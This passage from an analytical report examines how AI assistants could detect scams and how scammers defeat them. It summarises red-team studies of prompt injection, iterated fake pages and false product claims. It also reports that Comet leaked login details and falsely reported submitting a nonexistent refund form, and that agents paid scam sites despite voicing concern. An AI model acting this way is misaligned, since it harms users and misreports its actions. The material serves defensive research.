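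Recognising a scam is also easier than knowing when the scammer will ask for money. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned victims' reports to an American consumer organisation into 11,573 structured scam conversations, then tested how well models could estimate, turn by turn, whether the request for money or information was about to come. The score is the probability that a model rates a turn near the end as riskier than an earlier one, the same measure that Herley uses for a scammer's skill. A formula that only counted turns scored 77.6 per cent. A small language model trained on these conversations scored 83.4 per cent, and four large general-purpose models scored between 63 and 70 per cent. An assistant that waited until just before the request to warn the user would therefore often mistime the warning.

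An assistant could also follow what the user does without reading every message. *ORACLE* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short descriptions of phone activity, such as joining a job group, installing an unfamiliar app and then opening a banking app. It inserted scams from Chinese police reports into other people's ordinary phone use, producing 3,061 histories of about 15 days each. The models received ten events at a time.

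GPT-5.1 gave at least one alert in 73.4 per cent of the scams. The first alert came 51 per cent of the way through on average, with missed scams counted as 100 per cent. This implies that in the scams it caught, the first alert came about a third of the way through on average, which would often be early enough to save most of the money.

False alerts are the main problem. GPT-5.1 had a false-alert rate of 13.9 per cent. If that applies to each group of ten events, a user with only about six events a day, as in the test, would get a false alert roughly once a week, and most people use their phones far more. The researchers' own, much smaller model did worse on unfamiliar scams. When they left three types out of its training, the share of scams it caught fell from 64.2 to 48.7 per cent and false alerts rose from 13.9 to 22.4 per cent. Giving it a few examples of the new types to consult, without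 retraining, recovered about half of the lost detections.

The timing of a warning also affects the scammer's costs. In the compound illustration, a month of conversation with a human worker costs the syndicate $56, so it loses about $14 on a user who drops out after a week and $56 on one who refuses to pay at the end of the month. With AI, the figures are $1.40 and $5.60. A late refusal still costs the scammer more, but with AI the difference is too small to justify any additional risk to the user.

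### Detectors already on phones

Google's scam detection for Android phones covers both calls and text messages. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the call feature stores no audio or transcripts and is "not 100% accurate". It is off by default, so people who never think about scams are the least likely to have it on. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announces that the feature is being extended to Samsung phones.

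The software checks only people who are not in the user's contacts, according to The Stack's *Google's anti-scam AI will analyse your texts and calls*. This protects the privacy of friends and reduces false alarms. But a victim who has chatted with a scammer for a week may well save the number, and the software would then presumably stop checking. It also cannot follow a conversation to another company's messaging app, where scammers usually move it.

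Google's evidence that these features help comes mostly from what users report. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* cites the company's research and a survey of people testing the feature, and concludes that alerts have helped people avoid scams. It also refers to an "impact for billions of users", which describes the number of people who have Google's protections, not the number who would otherwise have lost money. The polling company YouGov surveyed 5,000 smartphone users in the United States, India and Brazil for Google's *How Android protects you from scams* (2025). Android users reported receiving fewer scam texts than iPhone users and feeling safer.

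None of this evidence measures prevented losses. Android and iPhone users differ in many ways that could affect how many scam texts they receive. A filter that works well may also leave people feeling safer than they are. A separate evaluation, which Google cites and describes as funded, compared phones' security features rather than what happened to their owners. Google could learn more by switching the feature on for a random group of willing users and comparing their losses with those of a similar group still waiting for it.

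### Why a correct warning can fail

A detector prevents a loss only if the user acts on its warning. By the time the warning appears, the victim may have spent weeks hearing the scammer's version of events. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, refer to cases in which bank employees failed to talk customers out of paying probable fraudsters. They attribute these failures partly to anchoring, the tendency to interpret new information to fit a first impression. The FBI's calls to victims of cryptocurrency fraud seem to have had more success.

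Tan and colleagues tried a different kind of warning. Their assistant predicts what a scammer would write next and shows this only to the user, along with a score for how likely the conversation is to be a scam. If the other person then writes something similar, the match suggests a scam, whereas in an honest conversation the prediction looks obviously out of place.

They tested the idea on 78 people, who each judged eight written conversations, four of them scams. People without help were right 89.6 per cent of the time, and those with the assistant 95.2 per cent. About 70 per cent of the improvement came from a fake job offer, which 64 per cent of people without help and 95 per cent of those with the assistant recognised. At least 94 per cent of people without help recognised each of the other three scams, which left little room for improvement. Most of the rest of the improvement came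 from the honest conversations, which people judged correctly 91.0 per cent of the time without help and 93.5 per cent with it.

The assistant in this experiment was always right, because the researchers set its scores by hand and made its "predictions" by rewording what the scammer actually wrote next. Even so, the people who had its help made 16 wrong judgements out of 336, including 5 scams they accepted as genuine. Unlike these participants, a real victim has a relationship with the scammer, money at stake and an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes.

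In a second experiment, an AI explained why each conversation was or wasn't a scam. The explanations didn't improve people's accuracy, although people without help were already right 95.1 per cent of the time. Explanations may still help with harder cases, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that users who understand a warning will follow it.

The paper's abstract highlights the finding that the people most at risk are often the least receptive to AI help. This finding is based on participants under 25, who did worse on the fake job offer and seldom rated the AI's predictions as helpful. But the margins of error in the paper's regressions imply that only one person under 25 received the predictions, so the ratings can't be generalised to young people.

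There is fairly encouraging evidence that an assistant could make such predictions for real scams. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to write like a scammer and tried it on conversations that volunteers brought from their own phones. Its replies fitted 14 of 16 scams and only 4 of 14 ordinary conversations. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 79 per cent of what the scammers went on to do when the number of predictions was unlimited, and 64 per cent when it was limited. An assistant could therefore tell its user in the second week to expect an invitation to a trading platform. If the invitation comes, the user has a reason to believe the assistant's next warning.

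### Questioning or delaying a payment

An assistant that acts when the user pays needs to see the payment details before the money leaves and have permission to hold the payment back. If the user then decides not to pay, d falls, and the scammer has wasted the whole conversation. A limit on payments to new recipients also lowers G, because the scammer gets less before anyone notices.

A pause gives other people time to intervene. R Street Institute's *Scams Were Already Awful. Then They Got AI* (2026) describes Abigail, a woman in southern California who fell in love online with a man who called himself Steve. At his urging, she sold her home quickly. A few days before she was due to send him $70,000, her daughter questioned her, watched one of Steve's video messages and recognised it as an AI-generated deepfake.

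Abigail had by then sent more than $81,000 in cash, money orders, Bitcoin, gift cards and Zelle transfers. No single bank or payment company could have seen the whole pattern. She had also sold her home for $350,000 when similar homes were worth about $550,000, so she lost more on the sale than in all her payments to Steve. A check on those payments would not have prevented the sale. An assistant that had followed the conversation might at least have questioned why an online boyfriend was rushing her to sell.

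An assistant could help someone like the daughter step in sooner. The user would name a trusted contact in advance and decide when the assistant may involve that person, for instance before a first payment of more than $5,000 to anyone it cannot identify. The contact needs to know only that the user should talk to someone before paying. Abigail's case shows that a relative can succeed, but one case doesn't show how often. The contact may also be busy, mistaken or dishonest.

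Delaying a payment is worth the inconvenience only if fraud is likely enough. Suppose that one in 2,000 large first payments is fraudulent, that the average loss would be $20,000, and that half of the victims change their minds during a day's pause. Delaying every large first payment would save an average of $5 per payment, an amount many people would pay to avoid the wait. If the assistant delayed only suspicious payments, of which one in 50 was fraudulent, each delay would save an average of $200. Accurate detection therefore matters even when a person makes the final decision.

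Large payments are a sensible place to start, since a small share of victims accounts for most of the money lost. But the first payments in an investment scam are often small, so the assistant should add up everything the user has sent to the same person or platform, including payments through other banks, and look at how fast the total is growing.

### Helping after a loss

Once the money has been sent, speed matters most. The assistant needs the payment records, the conversation and permission to contact the bank and the police. It could then collect the account numbers, times and messages within minutes and ask the bank to recall the transfer. Every payment recovered lowers G. Banks can sometimes freeze a transfer in time, as in the Missouri case, but recovery is much less likely for cash, gift cards and most cryptocurrency.

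Reporting helps other people too. Most victims never complain to the authorities, and the R Street Institute notes that nearly half of Americans are reluctant to admit being scammed online. More victims might report the scam if an assistant wrote the report and they only had to approve it. Banks and platforms could then close the scammer's accounts sooner, which raises C when each new identity costs money.

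Past victims also need protection from follow-up scams. For a year or two after a scam, the assistant could treat any offer to recover the lost money as suspicious. False alarms would be a smaller problem here, since a larger share of recovery offers are scams.

### Privacy and the right to decide

An assistant could protect its user best if it read every message, listened to calls and saw every account. But it would then hold the information that a scammer or an abusive partner would most like to have, and it would read messages from people who never agreed to let it. Gao and colleagues, whose system uses only short summaries of phone activity, still warn that others could use such software for large-scale monitoring and profiling.

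Running the assistant on the phone keeps this information on the device, but a phone can run only fairly small models. In one test, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) had a false-alert rate of 14.8 per cent, and one with 0.6 billion had a rate of 26.7 per cent. The system that Adnan and colleagues built to keep conversations private uses a model with 671 billion parameters, which people could run on a server they control but not on a phone. As a compromise, a small model on the phone could read everything and send only suspicious conversations, with names removed, to a larger model.

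Users could also give the assistant more access as the stakes rise. It might read only strangers' messages at first, ask to follow a particular conversation when money comes up, and look at bank accounts only when the user is about to pay someone new. The assistant would take longer to notice a scammer who moved slowly, but the user would give up much less privacy in the years when no one tried to defraud them.

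Adults are free to send money to people their relatives dislike, and some investments that look foolish are legitimate. An assistant should therefore keep to facts it can check. It can establish that a trading platform has no licence, or that a video is probably fake, without judging the user's choice of romantic partner.

Users can also set rules for payments in advance. Someone might ask for a one-day pause on large payments to anyone they haven't paid before, and keep the right to go ahead afterwards. A scammer may tell the user to switch the pause off, so the user could also choose to delay any change to the rule by a day.

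## How scammers can defeat or exploit the assistant

Once many targets have assistants, scammers will adapt. They can rewrite a message until the assistant stops flagging it, plant instructions in a page it reads, deceive it with a fake shop or a false claim, or persuade the user to overrule it. An assistant that can spend money may also lose it to a scam its user would not have fallen for.

### Testing a scam before sending it

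A scammer can subscribe to a popular assistant, test messages on it in private and send only those that pass. A high detection rate therefore protects users less than it appears to. Suppose an assistant catches 95 per cent of scam messages and gives every user the same verdict on the same text. A scammer would need to try about 20 versions to find one that passes. At 3 cents per version, the cost of the AI-written emails at the German university, that would come to about 60 cents. The version that passes would then get past the assistant for every user. The search might take longer because similar versions tend to get similar verdicts, but it would still be cheap.

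*AgenticBlabbering*, from the security company Guardio, describes a test on Comet, a Perplexity web browser that can click links and fill in forms for its user. A program showed Comet a crude fake login page for a pet shop, recorded the problems Comet found and rewrote the page to fix them. Comet rejected three versions but accepted the fourth, less than four minutes after the test began. It then handed over the user's login details and reported that it had submitted a refund form that did not exist. Guardio sells protection against scams and describes only one run, so four minutes may not be typical.

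*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a similar effect in tests of the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for letting AI agents make purchases. The researchers wrote product descriptions meant to make a shopping agent fetch another customer's payment details. Over three rounds of rewriting, the success rate rose from 32 to 60 and then 90 per cent, with no change to the agent's model. They also let AI models rewrite attacks after seeing a text filter's verdict. The rewritten versions got past the filter 79 per cent of the time for one type of attack and 17 per cent for another.

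Guardio recommends that AI browsers stop without explaining why. This would slow scammers down, but they would still learn whether a page had passed, and honest users would have less reason to believe the warning. It may work better to use information that a scammer's test account lacks, such as whom the user has paid before and how much they usually spend. A page that passed in the scammer's tests could then fail when a real user visits it.

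### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

In a prompt injection attack, a scammer plants text in material that an AI agent will read, to make the agent follow the scammer's instructions instead of its user's. The text may be in an email, a product review or an invisible part of a web page. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the planted text together and cannot always distinguish the user's instructions from the scammer's. Kohlbrenner, a researcher at the University of Washington, says that agents remain vulnerable to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for.

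*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so a real attacker would probably do worse. But attempts cost little, and even a rate of 0.5 per cent means one success in every 200.

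An injection's success also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. *LivePI* (2026) compared injections sent through different channels. Attacks by email succeeded between 2 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while attacks through group chats succeeded against all the models tested. A protective assistant is exposed to chat attacks because it has to read chat messages to follow a long scam.

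An injection can also do damage after the agent has left the page. In an example from *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a product page for a computer monitor ended with a forged customer question and answer. This contained a claim that the shop had changed its payment address and a request that the agent save a note about the change for future orders. A model from the Qwen family did so. A user who checked only that day's shopping might see nothing wrong.

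Newer models resist planted instructions better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 test scenarios, though the true rate could still be up to about 2 per cent. In a broader test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45 per cent worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

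### False shops and false facts

Agents can also fall for the frauds that deceive people. For *Scamlexity*, Guardio built a fake Walmart site and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet sometimes refused and sometimes left the checkout to the user. In other runs it entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Guardio doesn't say how often each outcome occurred.

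In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites on their own computers and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. An agent counted as deceived if it completed the harmful step, for example by paying. Separately, they asked the same models whether each site was a scam, and included 53 legitimate sites for comparison.

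| Model | Deceived during a task | Recognised the scam when asked | Called an honest site a scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

The models could nearly always recognise a scam, but they often didn't use this ability while carrying out a task. In 45 per cent of the cases where an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent paid 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100 roubles, while mentioning both sums. Agents went ahead in 28 per cent of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2 per cent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They seem to have learned that passwords are sensitive without becoming equally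 careful with money.

The researchers added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying. Across the three models they tried this on, deception fell from about 25 per cent to about 1 per cent. Task completion on legitimate sites also fell, by 3 percentage points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

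These rates may not carry over to the open web. Most of the six models are smaller, cheaper versions, and stronger ones might do better. But the researchers made sure every scam site showed a warning sign before the agent paid, adding one themselves on about half of the sites. A shop that never delivers may show no such sign. No people took the same test, so it is unclear whether agents are easier to deceive than their users.

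Sellers can also manipulate agents on an otherwise honest marketplace. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, spread fear about their competitors or planted instructions in their descriptions (prompt injections). These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although strong injections sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models.

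All the models, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. A scammer using software that replies instantly could therefore win business from honest sellers without making a better-looking offer.

False facts are harder to filter out than planted instructions because they contain no command. Louck and colleagues added a false claim to a product listing, such as that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. This led 17 Google models to recommend the more expensive product in 23 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 did so in 41 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2 per cent. Newer models were not reliably better at resisting this attack. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate and its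 successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the highest.

Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest version of the claim all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it followed the claim in all 12 trials. The protection evidently covered text that users typed or pasted but not text the assistant found for itself, which is where a dishonest seller's claims would appear.

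### When a genuine warning looks like an attack

An assistant that resists outside text can also dismiss a genuine warning. In one conversation from Squire's free-furniture experiment, reported in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Muse played both the seller and the buyer. In its second message, the seller stepped out of its role to warn that the arrangement was a common scam and to tell the buyer not to send money before having the furniture. The buyer concluded that this was an injection meant to stop the payment, and that its own instructions took priority. The seller then returned to its pitch and offered to split the delivery fee, and the buyer paid. Muse buyers reasoned about warnings as injections in 35 conversations, and Kimi buyers in 5.

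The simulated buyers were instructed to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more likely to stay in role. But a real assistant faces the same difficulty, because training against prompt injection teaches a model to distrust outside text that tries to change what it is doing, and a genuine warning also tries to do this. An assistant that obeyed every warning would be no safer, because scammers use warnings too. For example, a caller may pose as the bank and say that a customer's savings are in danger to get the customer to move the money.

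An assistant could resolve much of this by letting outside text make it more cautious but never less. A stranger's message could lead it to pause and investigate, but could not make it pay, add a payee or relax a limit. The buyer in Squire's experiment would then have held back the delivery fee while it looked into the scheme, whether or not it believed the warning. But anyone who could put text in front of the assistant could then delay its user's purchases. A dishonest business might, for example, spread false health warnings about its competitors, as some did in Microsoft's simulated market.

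### Turning the user against the assistant

A scammer who cannot get an instruction past the assistant can ask the victim to give it instead. The victim might tell the assistant that an unknown payee is a builder, or keep talking to the scammer on a phone the assistant cannot access. A loyal assistant is supposed to follow its user's wishes, so it has little defence against a user who lies to it on the scammer's advice. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested already tended to treat a request as permission. In 317 of the 354 cases where a deceived agent had expressed concern, it gave the user's request as a reason for going ahead.

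Some scams already ask people to turn off their security software. One of the rebuilt sites offers a test version of Discord, a chat program, and asks the user to disable virus protection before installing it. A scammer could also ask a victim to turn off an assistant, perhaps by claiming that it is blocking a profitable investment or spying for the bank. After weeks of friendly conversation with the scammer, the victim may well trust them more than the assistant.

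Frequent false alarms make this easier. Herley observes that they have led computer users to ignore security warnings, and that a single false alarm in McAfee's antivirus software sent millions of computers into endless restarts in 2010. Scammers could deliberately cause more false alarms by sending harmless but suspicious-looking messages until the user gets tired of the warnings. At a few cents per message, this would cost little compared with the gain from a long investment scam.

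A one-day delay on changes to payment rules would make the assistant harder to switch off in a hurry, especially if it also told the user's trusted contact about the request. But the delay could be a problem in a real emergency, and it can't help if the victim pays from an account the assistant can't access.

### Advising and paying

When a scammer deceives an assistant that only gives advice, the user still has to make the payment and may notice something wrong. If the assistant can make the payment itself, there may be no person to spot the problem before the money is sent. People who would never buy from a fake shop themselves could then become viable targets, because their assistant would buy from it. The scammer also avoids much of the work, since an assistant can be asked for money without weeks spent gaining its trust.

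An assistant that wrongly says something looks safe can be worse than no advice if it stops users from having doubts of their own. In another of Guardio's tests, Comet found an email claiming to be from a bank, opened the link and helped the user fill in a fake login page. The user never had to look at the sender's address and might reasonably have assumed that the assistant had checked it.

The results from Wu and colleagues suggest using the same model in two separate roles, one to carry out tasks and the other to check payments. The agents were deceived in 22 per cent of attempts while carrying out tasks, but when asked directly, they recognised 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them. If a separate check had to approve each payment, and performed as well as in that test, about 1 per cent of attempts would still end in a loss. The check would also wrongly stop about 4 per cent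 of purchases from honest sites. Scammers could test their pages against it too, so its error rate would probably rise once it was widely used.

### One flaw and many users

When many people rely on the same assistant, a scammer who finds one flaw can exploit all of them. In an example from Herley's model, 1 per cent of people are viable targets and the scammer finds 34 per cent of them. If the viable targets instead fall into 20 groups with different weaknesses, each needing its own attack, the scammer finds only 1.96 per cent of them. In a population of one million, that is 196 victims instead of 3,400. An exploitable flaw in a widely used assistant could remove this protection by exposing all 20 groups to the same attack.

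Diversity helps less when attacks are cheap. With the free-furniture scam's gain of $70 and cost of 11.5 cents per attempt, and the other assumptions unchanged, the scammer would find 97 per cent of viable people if they all shared one weakness and 60 per cent if they had 20 different ones. Diversity would still prevent more than a third of the losses, but the difference would shrink from 17-fold to 1.6-fold.

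Assistants from different companies may also be less diverse than they seem. Separate brands may run on the same underlying model, and attacks can carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A scammer could therefore develop an attack against the best-defended assistant and have a good chance of success against the rest.

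One advantage of a shared assistant is that its maker can fix a flaw for everyone at once, and a report from the first victim can protect the others. Whether this outweighs the risk depends on how much money the scammer can take before the maker fixes the flaw.

### Limiting what the assistant can spend

The Agent Payments Protocol's security document describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible. The protocol relies instead on limits that hold even if an attacker controls the agent. It has fields for a list of approved payees and a maximum amount, but Louck and colleagues found that one of its two sample shopping agents, for purchases that a user confirms, leaves both empty. They tested these limits and others they designed on purchases that dishonest sellers had manipulated.

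| Limit | What it caught | What it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved payees only | All 634 redirected payments | – |
| Maximum set at the expected price | All 534 inflated prices | All 597 unrequested extras, because the total stayed the same |
| Order must match the listing | Added items and changed prices or payees | All 68 switches to a more expensive product |
| Ask before buying the more expensive of two suitable products | All 68 of those switches | Products promoted at the lowest price |

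The list of approved payees would also have defeated the false note about the shop's new payment address. But like a bank's payee check, it doesn't protect against a fraudster the user has approved. Users would also have to approve every new shop, which makes an agent less convenient.

Confirmation has a similar drawback because it can interrupt honest purchases. On 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule interrupted all 16 users who had not stated a budget and none of the 8 who had. People who have to confirm many honest purchases may start to approve everything. The confirmation should show the payee and amount recorded by the bank or payment system, because an agent controlled by an attacker may give a misleading summary.

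Separating the assistant's permissions limits the damage with fewer requests for the user's approval. One part of the assistant could read websites and messages but have no power to pay. Another could pay but see only the item, price and payee, so that hidden instructions never reached it. The wallet can also issue a payment code that works once, for one seller and one order, so the assistant doesn't need the user's account details. Louck and colleagues note that a similar existing design reduces the agent's usefulness by several percentage points. Separation also does not help if the first part chooses a fake shop and passes on an order that looks normal.

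A spending limit reduces how much a scammer can take from each victim, but not the number of victims. If an assistant can spend $50 without asking, a flaw that affects 100,000 users could still cost them $5 million in total. Payment companies could pause payments when thousands of assistants suddenly start paying the same new account, but this might also delay payments to an honest shop with an unexpectedly popular product.

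## Making scammers waste their effort

A defender can also raise the scammer's costs. In a decoy conversation, also called scambaiting, a program poses as a victim to waste a scammer's effort or collect evidence. Hobbyists did this themselves long before language models existed. AI makes decoys cheap enough to run in large numbers, but it also makes it cheaper for scammers to talk to them.

### Responders who never pay

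In his 2012 paper on Nigerian scams, Herley proposed reducing scammers' profit with decoys, who look like plausible victims but never pay. This option was relatively unexplored. He observed that most defences instead make people harder to deceive, reduce the scammer's gain or raise the cost of every attempt, for example by charging for email. In his profit equation, decoys increase the number of failed attempts, each of which costs the scammer C.

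Decoys would reduce the number of victims by less than his figures suggest. With a gain 20 times the cost and the 90 per cent classifier, reducing the density of viable targets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts actual victims as a share of the population 45-fold. But decoys reduce density by enlarging the population, not by removing viable targets. A tenfold reduction takes nine decoys for every real person, which makes the population ten times larger, so the number of victims falls by a factor of 4.5.

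Suppose 1,000 people reply to a scammer and 10 of them are viable. Each viable person brings in $2,500 and each failed attempt costs $20. A scammer who pursues everyone earns 10 × $2,500 − 990 × $20 = $5,200. Adding 500 decoys costs the scammer another $10,000, which turns the profit into a loss of $4,800. About 260 decoys would be enough to remove the profit.

A scammer who chooses targets well is harder to hurt. The table extends the illustration to a scammer with the 90 per cent classifier.

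| Scammer's profit | No decoys | 500 decoys that look like other non-viable people | 500 decoys that look like viable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues everyone | $5,200 | −$4,800 | −$4,800 |
| Selects targets | $16,900 | $15,100 | $8,700 |

Decoys that look like ordinary time-wasters barely reduce the selective scammer's profit, because the scammer already avoids most such people. Those that pass for victims cut it roughly in half. Eliminating the profit would take 1,250 convincing decoys, or 125 for each viable victim, because at that ratio even the most promising responder isn't worth a $20 attempt.

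### When a conversation costs two cents

If AI cuts C to 2 cents, the scammer earns $24,980 by pursuing all 1,000 people, and removing that profit would take about 1.25 million decoys. Decoys would then make up 99.9 per cent of everyone who replies.

The defender has to pay for these conversations too. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on decoys in cyber defence, defines the deception exchange rate as the resources attackers waste divided by the defender's total cost, including AI, staff and risk. Suppose a decoy conversation costs the defender 2 cents, counting only the AI. Against a scammer who spends $20 on each conversation, the rate is 1,000, and 260 decoys remove the $5,200 profit for about $5. Against a scammer who also spends 2 cents, the rate is 1, so removing $25,000 of profit costs the defender about $25,000, plus the cost of staff and phone numbers.

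Wasting time therefore works best against human labour. Against automated scammers, a decoy has to obtain something more valuable than their time.

### Decoys that talked to real scammers

The best evidence from real scammers comes from *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025), which analysed five months of a company's decoy emails. Using ten invented identities, the company wrote to 2,638 addresses that it had good reason to think belonged to scammers. ChatGPT drafted the replies to find out where the scammers wanted money sent.

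Scammers replied in 1,285 cases (48.7 per cent). About half of the addresses that produced no reply were already inactive. In 466 conversations, or 17.7 per cent of all those started, the scammer gave details of a mule account. The paper's abstract reports a rate of about 32 per cent for active exchanges, which matches 466 out of 1,468. The rate among the 1,285 scammers who replied is 36 per cent. Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days.

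Staff reviewed every message before it went out. For 120 days they sent the AI's drafts unchanged, and for another 34 days they could edit them. Editing made almost no difference to the share of scammers who disclosed an account (17.3 per cent with editing and 17.8 per cent without). Disclosures came sooner with editing, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but the 34-day period was too short to include the slowest conversations, which would lower the average.

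The scammers sent 9,320 messages and the decoys sent 9,477. If each message took a person one minute, the scammers spent almost 160 hours in total and so did the reviewers, so the account details were the only clear gain.

*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes Chatterbox, an AI persona built as a decoy for longer scams. In one exchange, a scammer asked to move to another platform five days after first contact, then introduced an investment, and finally tried to take money through a fake app or website. A decoy has to keep up its story through all these steps to learn where the money would go.

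The Australian company Apate runs decoys on a much larger scale. Lacsina, in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, reports 2.5 million conversations, an average of about three and a half minutes each. If a compound worker costs $20,000 a year, as assumed earlier, and works 3,000 hours a year, 17 years of round-the-clock time is worth about $1 million. This is a small sum for an industry that takes billions, and about an eighth of the $8.15 million that Apate has raised in seed funding.

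Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦), in *“假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a pilot with the phone company TPG. The pilot diverted more than 280,000 suspected scam calls to Apate's bots and used up over 100 days of scammers' time. The longest call lasted 54 minutes, but the average was only about half a minute. Many callers evidently hung up almost at once, perhaps because they recognised a bot or were using software that hangs up quickly.

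### Scammers who suspect a decoy

Satyam and colleagues modelled what happens when scammers know that some of their targets are decoys. The simulated scammer starts with a belief, p, that the other person is a real victim. If 30 per cent of targets are decoys, p starts at 0.7. Each reply then gives the scammer a signal, s, and the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

new p = P(s | victim)·p / [P(s | victim)·p + P(s | decoy)·(1 − p)]

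For example, a reply that is twice as likely to come from a decoy as from a real victim lowers the scammer's belief that the target is real from 70 to 54 per cent, and three such replies lower it to 23 per cent. The scammer uses this belief to decide whether to continue, test the target or give up. The scammer loses 5 units for each turn with a decoy and 20 for giving up, and gains 100 when a victim pays.

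The researchers ran 2,000 simulated conversations for each setting. Scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up between 55 and 60 per cent of targets. This threshold depends on the costs they chose, which meant that 20 turns with a decoy cancelled out one payment. In the free-furniture scam, where each turn costs about half a cent, it would take about 14,000 turns to cancel out a $70 payment.

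More decoys also made scammers more cautious. As decoys rose from 5 to 80 per cent of targets, the share of conversations that scammers abandoned rose from under 1 per cent to 77.6 per cent, and the share of decoys that obtained account details fell from 39.4 to 3.5 per cent. Decoys obtained the most account details in total when they made up about 45 per cent of targets, so a defender who wanted as many details as possible would use fewer decoys than one who wanted to make scamming unprofitable. The scammers' caution did little to protect the real victims they reached, whose chance of paying stayed near 50 per cent except when decoys were very common.

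Raising the scammer's ability to detect decoys from 0 to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the disclosure rate from 22.9 to 9.7 per cent for decoys that pressed for account details. The comparison labelled "equal pace" is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that the arms race favours the defender when both sides improve at the same pace. In that comparison, the decoys' disguise improves to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 while detection improves only to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, so the defender is ahead at every step.

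In practice, decoys may be easy to recognise. Those in the study by Siadati and colleagues kept reusing phrases such as "let me know where to send the money", which a scammer who compared conversations would soon notice. Scammers can also ask for a video call or other proof that the target is real, though such tests take effort and may put off genuine victims.

### Running up an automated scammer's bill

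Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, tried to raise C for AI scammers directly. Their software, TokenTrap, answers a suspected AI scammer with a harmless request that takes a lot of computing to process. The main example asks it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem unsolved at the time. They tested TokenTrap on a small language model running on one graphics card, not on real scammers. The model ran as a single agent that revised its own answers, as a team with a supervisor and an auditor, or as three equal agents that had to agree.

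| Arrangement | TokenTrap, tokens in 50 rounds | Compared with a single reply | Generic follow-up, tokens in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,333,546 | 2,487 times | 1,310,624 |
| Team with an auditor | 866,520 | 1,616 times | 1,297,106 |
| Three equals | 304,447 | 568 times | 1,317,531 |

TokenTrap's large multiples come from comparing 50 rounds of conversation with a single reply of about 536 tokens. A generic request to continue, repeated for 50 rounds, used about as many tokens as TokenTrap with the single agent and more than TokenTrap in the other two arrangements. So most of the extra token use comes from keeping the conversation going, which an ordinary decoy also does.

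The totals also depend on the scammer's software rejecting every answer. When the researchers replaced the team's always-rejecting auditor with a cooperative one, consumption fell from about 922,000 tokens to 8,200. They controlled the auditor's instructions, but a defender can only send messages and hope that the scammer's system behaves like the original auditor. A scammer could also limit the number of rounds, and the single agent had used only about 7,000 tokens after five.

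Xing and colleagues did not measure the cost in money. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, the largest token total would cost 13 cents. Adding this to the 2-cent conversation in the illustration would reduce the number of decoys needed from 1.25 million to about 170,000. A scammer whose software ignored requests unrelated to the scam would avoid nearly all of this added cost.

### Finding the accounts

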